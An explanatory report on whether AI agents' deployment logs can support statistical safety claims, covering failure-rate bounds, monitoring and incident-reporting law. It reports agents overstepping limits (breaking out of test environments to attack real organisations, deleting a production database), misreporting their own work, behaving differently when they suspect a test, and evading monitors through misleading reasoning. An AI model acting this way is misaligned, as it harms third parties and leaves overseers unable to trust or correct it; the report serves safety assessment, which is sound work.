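Incident reports sometimes omit the failure itself. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. An analyst who relied on the original report would have counted a crash started by a human driver and missed that the software then moved the car with a person under it.

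## Deployment logs of AI agents as operating history

A popular AI agent can build an operating history much faster than a fleet of cars. Coding agents write and run programs on a user's computer, while computer-use agents operate websites and other software much as a person would. Both work in a loop. The AI model reads the task, requests an action such as running a command or opening a page, receives the result and decides what to do next. Each request is a tool call, and the whole exchange from the first instruction to the last result is a session.

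### What a log contains

A full session log contains the developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), the user's messages, every tool call and its output, the user's approvals and interruptions, and the model version. Warranty databases and maintenance records are far less detailed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes logs among the evidence for an AI safety case and recommends checking that they are recent, authentic and traceable to versions of the system.

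Often nobody holds the full log. Many companies build agents that send requests to a model through its developer's API. The developer sees those requests but may not know which belong to the same session or what the customer's software does with the answers.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls from its API and sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the API calls. About 80% of calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data, so they had Claude classify each call. Their checks found that Claude sometimes classified calls as involving a human when none was involved,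 so the 73% is an upper limit.

A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Usage at other companies can be quite different. Anthropic cites a 2025 study of Perplexity, an AI search company, in which productivity and learning tasks dominated.

### Thirty million sessions

Suppose a provider's coding agent completes 30 million sessions without a destructive act, meaning it never irreversibly deletes or changes something the user wanted to keep. Real agents have committed such acts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

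If all the conditions for a statistical claim held, the 95% upper bound on the rate of destructive acts would be 3.0/30 million, or 10⁻⁷ per session. With 100 million sessions a month, the provider could collect this record in nine days. But at that volume, a rate of 10⁻⁷ allows ten destructive acts a month. To support a limit of one a month, the provider would need 300 million sessions without a destructive act, which would take three months.

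### What has to stay the same

An agent's operating history applies to a specific combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions. Logs from an agent that can only read files provide almost no evidence about whether the same model would take destructive actions, such as deleting a database, if it had an administrator's password, because the read-only agent could not have taken them.

Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models five paraphrases of each task and found that some models were much more sensitive to wording than others. A provider therefore cannot assume that rewording the system prompt is harmless just because the model and tools stay the same. Most models coped well with renamed tool parameters, different date formats and simulated tool failures, although these tests covered only some of the changes an agent might encounter.

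Anthropic says Claude Code becomes more efficient daily. If each day's version of the hypothetical agent counted as a new item, it would have about 3.3 million sessions, which would give a bound of 9 × 10⁻⁷. That is nine times the bound from the full record, but still low for one day of use. The provider could combine several days if it showed that the changes between them did not affect destructive acts, much as clause 7.4.10 of IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis when conditions differ.

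Customers who add their own instructions and tools have weaker evidence. A company with 20,000 failure-free sessions on its own configuration can claim only that its failure rate is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per session. The provider's pooled record bounds only the average failure rate over all configurations.

### Changing users and tasks

The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and the way people use it has also changed. Anthropic measured the length of each turn, from when the agent starts working until it stops. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

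A log of 30 million turns would contain only 30,000 in the longest 0.1%. If none of those involved a destructive act, the 95% upper bound on the rate of destructive acts in such turns would be 10⁻⁴ per turn, a thousand times weaker than the bound for all turns. Someone who plans to leave an agent alone for an hour should use the weaker figure. If these long turns became 1% of use, the overall bound would increase tenfold under the profile formula from the Ariane 5 discussion.

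Users also supervise agents less closely as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. This affects the operating history because users who approve each action can stop some destructive ones.

For example, if users in the record skip approval in 20% of sessions and would stop nine out of ten destructive acts in the rest, 28% of attempted acts get through. The clean record then puts an upper bound of 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per session on the rate of attempts. If users later skip approval in 40% of sessions, 46% of attempts get through, and the bound on completed acts rises from 10⁻⁷ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per session, although the agent has not changed. Supervision may also be weakest on complex tasks, where it matters most. In the API data, 67% of tool calls for highly complex tasks had some human involvement,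 compared with 87% for the simplest ones.

An attacker can change the profile much faster than ordinary users do. Agents read web pages, emails and files, any of which may contain hidden instructions meant to hijack them. An attack that succeeds in 30% of attempts but appears in only one session in ten million would be tried about three times in the 30 million sessions, with a 34% chance that every attempt failed. If it spread to one session in 10,000, about 3,000 attacks would succeed each month. As with the insider who knows how to trigger a maintenance mode, the past frequency of an attack is a poor guide to its future frequency.

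### Sessions, tool calls or hours

The provider also has to choose a unit of exposure. If the average session has 20 tool calls and 15 minutes of work by the agent, the same clean record gives these bounds:

| Unit | Exposure | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 30 million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Tool call | 600 million | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Hour of work | 7.5 million | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Irreversible tool call | 4.8 million | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

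The last row assumes that 0.8% of calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's API sample. The figure per tool call looks best, but its denominator includes calls that only read files and could not have destroyed anything. Irreversible calls are a better unit for comparing agents with different habits, though a deletion may be reversible if the user has a backup. The rate per session is more useful to a user who wants to know the risk of giving the agent one more task.

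A developer may be unable to count sessions for agents that customers build on its API. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to link separate API requests. Sampling individual tool calls also gives extra weight to agents that make many calls per task. Some of those calls are not real exposure. Anthropic believes that many apparent data thefts in its sample were security tests. It also cannot tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and simulated trades add nothing to the operating history.

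### Dependence and inconsistent results

Steps within a session depend on one another. An agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy may act on that mistake for the next 50 calls, so the analyst should treat the session as one trial. Sessions may not be independent either, because an agent that returns to the same project finds the files it changed last time. Sessions from different users also often involve similar tasks on the same model, so the clustering correction from the discussion of fleets would reduce the 30 million further.

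Agents can also succeed on a task once and fail on it the next time. Rabanser and colleagues measured this with models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words, leaving only small effects such as rounding differences that vary with server load.

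If an agent succeeds on a proportion *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency score for that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. For example, one agent might solve 90% of tasks every time and never solve the rest, while another has a 90% chance on each attempt at every task. Both have 90% accuracy, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second only 0.64. The second agent would also have just a 59% chance of completing any given task five times in a row. (With only five runs the measured score is slightly too high on average; a task that an agent solves half the time would average 0.2.)

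Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Their overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well an agent judges its own chances of success, improved only slightly over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible gains on GAIA. However, the most recent leading models broke the τ-bench rules much less often, and serious violations were rare.

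These are useful measurements of common failures, but 26 tasks with five runs each give only 130 runs per model. Even if all the runs were independent and free of serious violations, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious violations would be 2.3%. Estimating a rate near 10⁻⁷ would require a much larger record. The study also used a single agent design for each benchmark and left out deliberate attacks.

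Inconsistent behavior by an agent does not invalidate a failure-rate bound calculated from its deployment logs, because the Bernoulli model allows each trial to have a random outcome, but it does make failures harder to investigate. If an agent deletes a database in one run out of 1,000 from the same starting point, engineers need about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it again. After a repair, they need about 3,000 replays without a deletion to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen below one in 1,000.

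### Deciding what counts as a failure

Whether an agent's command counts as a failure depends on what the user intended. Deleting a folder is correct if the user asked the agent to tidy up and meant that folder, but it is a failure if the user meant a different one. To classify the command, someone has to work out the user's intent, which the log may not show.

Even specialists make mistakes when they write tasks with fixed answers. An earlier review found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks significantly raised the agents' measured accuracy.

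Nobody could read 30 million sessions, so a provider would probably use an AI model to search for destructive acts, as Rabanser and colleagues did to find rule violations. If that model wrongly flagged one session in 10,000, people would have to check 3,000 false alarms. Any destructive act it failed to flag would be missing from the count, and the bound would be too low.

Interruptions are easier to count than failures but are a poor substitute for them. Anthropic had Claude examine 500,000 interruptions and found that people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users, who no longer approved each action in advance, interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, and that change in approval habits is probably part of the reason. The interruption rate therefore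 depends partly on the user, just as the takeover rate of an automated car depends partly on its safety driver.

### Narrow tasks with moderate targets

The conditions are much easier to meet for an agent with a narrow task. A company might use an agent only to sort customer requests into fixed categories, without letting it send messages or delete anything. The company could freeze the model, instructions and tools, define a failure as routing an urgent request to the wrong team, and have staff check every result.

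| Target failure rate | Failure-free requests needed (95%) | Time at 500 requests a day | Checking time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 6 days | 100 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 2 months | 1,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 20 months | 10,000 hours |

Many companies could realistically reach the first target, and a large company could reach the second. The third may take so long to reach that the model is out of date by then. A company would also have to watch for changes in its customers' requests, for example after it launches a new product.

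Developers of other machine-learning systems already collect this kind of evidence. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a method for estimating the performance of individual components from field data. The data often comes from "shadow mode", in which a component runs without affecting the system's safety. Engineers use statistics for selected components and qualitative arguments for the rest of the system. An agent could also run in shadow mode by proposing actions that nobody carries out. This works well for single decisions, such as sorting requests, but less well for long tasks, in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

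### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A sample with no failures may contain more information than the zero-failure formula uses. If 1,000 prompts produce no harmful answer, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.003 on the probability of a harmful answer per prompt. But a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some of those prompts may produce a harmful answer if repeated. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer and uses the highest probabilities to forecast what a larger number of prompts would produce.

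They estimate each prompt's probability of causing the harmful output, either by running the prompt many times or by reading the probability the model assigns to a particular answer. Let *Q*(*n*) be the value that this probability reaches or exceeds for only one prompt in *n*. They assume that −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same factor each time *n* increases tenfold, and they estimate this factor from the ten prompts in the sample with the highest probabilities.

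For example, if one prompt in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of causing harm and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance, the exponent has gone from −6 to −4, which is a division by 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 twice more gives −2.7 and then −1.8, so the forecast is that one prompt in 10,000 has at least a 0.2% chance of causing harm and one in 100,000 has at least a 1.7% chance.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the most dangerous prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a log-normal distribution. Forecasts for 90,000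 prompts from samples of 900 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

In another experiment, closer to the choices that agents face, Jones and colleagues gave a model various system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need the forecast.

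These results held for simulated deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the sample, and the prompts for both came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model. Their extrapolation covers a much shorter range than Butler and Finelli's debugging curves, but it also has no confidence level.

Applying the method to an agent would also take more work than applying it to a chatbot, because each repeated run of a logged session needs a fresh copy of the files, accounts and websites that the agent could change. For a safety claim, the method is probably most useful for finding sessions that nearly went wrong, so that the developer can fix the cause before it does damage. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest monitoring the highest measured probability as a warning of how close a model is to misbehaving.

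### AI classes in functional-safety standards

An agent's logs could earn formal credit only if a safety standard accepted them. ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI in safety functions, TR 5469, in 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical adoption. It divides AI technology into three classes:

| Class | Can engineers show that it is safe enough? |
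|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing functional-safety standards |
| II | Only partly with existing standards, but additional methods can cover the rest |
| III | No, because no suitable set of methods is known |

It also sorts uses of AI into levels: A for AI inside a safety system, B for AI that engineers use only to develop one, C for AI with an indirect effect on a safety function, and D for AI kept separate from the safety function. A coding agent that writes software for a brake controller would be at level B. After development, the model may keep learning only at level D, where even Class III technology is acceptable because the AI cannot affect the safety function. Deep-learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III than in Class I, so an agent based on a large language model would probably be in one of those classes.

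TR 5469 does not set requirements, so it cannot grant proven-in-use credit. It comes closest in a passage on complex environments, which mentions the statistical assumptions behind "proven in use" software and describes extending them to an AI system's surroundings as relatively novel. It also allows developers to consider "increased confidence from use" for tools used to build AI, such as compilers. An AI system's own incident statistics can provide continuing evidence of safety after approval, but they are not a way to obtain approval.

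According to the same document, a confidence interval for an AI system's error rate depends on test data being sufficiently similar to the data in real use. Ladkin and Littlewood want stateless design for any proven-in-use claim, but the document calls it inappropriate for AI. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that an agent's rate of unsafe actions could contribute to the kind of safety analysis that TR 5469 describes, though the paper does not present its framework as a safety standard.

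The third edition of IEC 61508 will use the same three classes. The draft scope of Part 1 applies the standard directly to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with a separate specification, TS 22440. It does not apply the standard to Class III software, although safety integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs it. IEC (2026) describes the change to Part 1 as a clarification of its scope. The draft scope of Part 3 mentions Classes II and III, but it is unclear whether the software requirements apply to them. Suppliers of Class I software could presumably use the proven-in-use route, but this is unlikely to benefit suppliers of agents.

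For Class II, the answer depends on TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, AI and functional-safety specialists are writing it together. The scope in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* covers requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect people from AI, and for AI as a development tool. The scope does not mention credit for operating history. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will contain examples, and the comment period on a committee draft of it closed in April 2026.

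## Failures missing from AI agent records

Thirty million sessions with no known destructive act support an upper bound of 10⁻⁷ per session only if someone would have found any such act that occurred. A complete agent log can still contain failures that nobody has recognised, as several AI companies discovered in 2026.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real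 organisations. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

The review missed a set of transcripts. According to Infosecurity Magazine, staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September.

During a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test (AISI, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the model had internet access by design in that case. CNN reported a similar incident at Meta in August, and The Indian Express reported one at Google in September.

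| Tester and model | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Staff found the missed transcripts in August |
| Anthropic, three incidents with Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model | April 2026 at the earliest | A review that began on 23 July found all three by the next day |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 | July 2026 | AISI identified it that month and reported it on 4 August |

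Just before Anthropic's review, the record for those 141,006 runs contained no known break-ins, so the zero-failure formula would have given a 95% upper bound of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ per run. The actual proportion of runs with break-ins was 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, about twice that bound. Complaints would not have corrected the record, because neither of the two organisations Anthropic could initially reach had noticed anything.

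After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to test a search method well. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20, so the result supports a detection rate of at least 47% at 95% confidence. The count of 481 million also greatly overstates exposure, since it includes training runs and other work in which the model presumably had no route to an outside system.

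These tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, and the company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A supplier could reasonably leave the incidents out of a released agent's failure count. They still matter to an assessor because the released agent may have the same weakness.

### Ordinary work that nobody checks

A break-in is usually recognisable once someone reads the transcript, but many everyday failures are harder to spot. Suppose a user asks an agent to merge two customer lists, and the agent's program drops every customer with a foreign address. The program runs without reporting an error, the customer total looks plausible and the user accepts the result. The log contains the faulty code, but nothing marks the session as a failure.

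The company may learn of the loss months later, when customers complain, and by then nobody may connect it with that session. An agent can also harm people who have no access to the log. In the July disclosures, 15 outside systems installed malicious software that Claude Mythos 5 had published, and the systems' owners could not have known that an AI test was responsible.

Users often correct an agent's mistake without reporting it. A programmer who deletes a wrong line has no reason to write to the provider, and the correction looks like normal editing. As with the Therac-25, a clean record is weaker evidence when users don't report failures.

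### What agents report about their own work

A provider that fills the gaps by asking the agent whether it succeeded can be misled. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two AI models to invent a better training method and found in October 2026 that their write-ups overstated the results.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran into a similar problem while testing whether Claude Fable 5.2 takes forbidden shortcuts. The model's descriptions of its solutions seemed so honest that peralice first suspected the automatic grader of raising false alarms. In fact, the numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the code, and the difference changed what the code did. Anyone who checked only the descriptions would have recorded those runs as successes. AISI likewise found that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, was much more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to produce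 output that was misleading compared with its own written reasoning.

A model's answer can also depend on how someone asks the question. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and interrupted the model with questions. The model acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% when promised that the operators would not read its answer. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time.

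Anthropic's first account, in July, described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation and judged the behaviour misaligned. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence by itself, identified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real for about 1% of its actions.

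The July account also described it as encouraging that the internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the log had recorded a lucky outcome. An assessor who counts only completed harm will overlook near misses like this one, although they are the best available evidence of what may happen next time.

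### Reviewing sessions at random

A provider can estimate how many failures it has missed by reviewing sessions that raised no alarm, much as plants proof-test shutdown valves that appear to be working. Suppose reviewers choose *m* unflagged sessions at random, would recognise any failure, and find none. At 95% confidence, the proportion of unflagged sessions that contain a failure is then below

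3.0 / *m*

The zero-failure formula also applies here, with reviews in place of operating hours. Showing that the missed rate is below 10⁻⁶ takes three million reviews. At ten minutes each, they would take 500,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 280 people. If reviewers recognise only 60% of failures, they need to do five million reviews.

A small audit adds little support to a strong claim. If a provider with 30 million sessions recorded as clean reviews 3,000 of them and finds nothing wrong, as many as 30,000 could still contain a destructive act. Together, the records and the audit support an upper bound of 10⁻³ destructive acts per session, 10,000 times weaker than the original claim.

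Reviewing transcripts at random would also have been a slow way to find Anthropic's six runs. A random sample of 3,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 12% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have had to read about 55,000 transcripts.

The provider can reduce the work by leaving out sessions in which the failure could not have happened. Destructive acts, for example, are possible only in sessions that contain an irreversible action. If those make up 5% of all sessions, reviewing 150,000 of them at random without finding a failure gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵ within that group, and therefore 10⁻⁶ over all sessions. Anthropic's initial scan for internet access similarly narrowed its search to about 2% of the transcripts. Such a filter has to be very reliable, because the review will miss any failure in the sessions it excludes. The provider can check the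 filter by reviewing some of those sessions.

Another method is to plant known failures among the sessions. If reviewers catch all 300 of them, their detection rate for failures of that kind is at least 99%, at 95% confidence. If they then find no real failures in all 30 million sessions, that would support an upper bound of about 10⁻⁷ on the failure rate per session, with at least 90% confidence in the two bounds together. This takes far less preparation than three million manual reviews, but it works only if the planted failures resemble the real ones, including those that nobody has thought of.

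### Automated reviewers and shared errors

In practice, reviewing millions of sessions requires AI models. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. Anthropic ran two of its monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents and published some figures. One is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action before the agent takes it. The other is an offline monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.8, which reads transcripts afterwards and looks mainly for sabotage.

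| Share of actions flagged | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-mode classifier | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Enough to flag the incident |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | About 50% | Not published | None |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. By contrast, it detected the internal research model's incident only because that model wrote about the harm it had caused. A provider should therefore have transcripts reviewed both with and without the agent's reasoning.

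Three incidents are too few to estimate a general detection rate, and a share of actions is different from a share of sessions. Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, built to block escapes from test environments, reliably catch this behaviour. But it built them after the incidents, so their success on these transcripts is weak evidence that they would catch a new kind of failure.

Using a second reviewer helps less if both make the same mistakes. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. With two reviewers, the equivalent estimate is

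total failures ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Suppose a set of sessions contains 100 failures. Half are obvious, and each of two reviewers catches 90% of them. The other half come with a convincing explanation from the agent, and each reviewer catches 10% of those. Each reviewer then finds 50 failures, and about 41 of these are the same. The formula estimates the total as 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Together the reviewers have found 59, so they seem to have missed only two failures when they have missed 41.

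AI models trained on similar data may well accept the same explanations, and both the agent and the monitor in Anthropic's test were Claude models. A human expert, or a check that does not rely on the transcript, is more likely to make different mistakes. For example, network records could show whether an agent reached an outside system, and a comparison with the previous day's backup could show whether files are missing.

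Reviewers who depend on AI agents' written reasoning may soon have less of it to read. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. In their tests for AISI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

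### Models that suspect a test

Tests can supply failures that ordinary logs lack, because the tester knows the right answer and can check every run. But a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests the institute ran before models were released. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, 凤凰网 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its reasoning.

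In statistical terms, the model's suspicion is part of the operational profile. Suppose Mythos 5.2 completes 10,000 such tests without a failure. The usual 95% bound is 3 × 10⁻⁴ per run. If an assessor wants to rely only on runs in which the model did not raise the possibility of a test, 400 remain and the bound is 7.5 × 10⁻³. This may be too strict, because considering a possibility is different from acting on it. It may also be too lenient, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. AISI figures quoted in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) show the two moving in opposite directions:

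| Model | Recognised a test when asked afterwards | Mentioned a test unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

Models may be especially good at recognising tests that involve agent tasks. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which models sorted transcripts into tests and real use. The best model scored 0.95 on agent tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

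Models sometimes behave better when they suspect a test. When peralice added a line to one task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of taking shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and naming the wrong objective made its results worse. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line both mentioned a test and hinted at its objective. In Anthropic's incidents,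 too, agents behaved more harmfully when they wrongly believed that everything was simulated.

An assessor cannot correct for test awareness by adding a fixed safety margin, because even the direction of the error is uncertain. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a similar complaint about Mythos 5.2. Anthropic analysed the model's internal activity and found that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, but said little about how much, or in which direction, the model's behaviour changed.

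One check is to compare how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in ordinary traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds similar rates, except in tests of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The report acknowledges that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Comparing actual behaviour in matched situations, as Hsu and Arnesen did, gives stronger evidence but requires reliable reviews of ordinary use. Until those exist, test results and deployment logs should have separate bounds. A bad test result still deserves attention. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even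 if the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

### Laws on reporting incidents

New laws require the developers of the most capable models to report some failures:

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
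| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay |

These laws are meant to alert authorities to serious harm and are less suited to collecting statistics. An agent that deletes one small company's customer list would probably not trigger a report under any of them, so the absence of reports is weak evidence about the rate of destructive acts. A deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't apply to a failure that nobody has found. Even if Anthropic's January incident had met California's definition, the 15-day deadline would not have started running until August.

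To support an operating-history claim, the provider would have to count every failure that fits the claim's definition, however little harm it did. It would also have to publish the number of sessions for each version of the agent and each set of tools and permissions. American regulators lack this kind of exposure figure for most driverless cars. Finally, the provider would need to explain how it looked for failures and state what fraction its reviewers catch.

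Each failure record should include the dates when the failure happened and when somebody discovered it. The gap between them shows how old a session must be before the absence of a reported failure is good evidence that none occurred. Anthropic's incidents took up to seven months to discover, whereas a popular agent can complete 30 million sessions in nine days. After those nine days, the records would not yet show failures that take months to discover.
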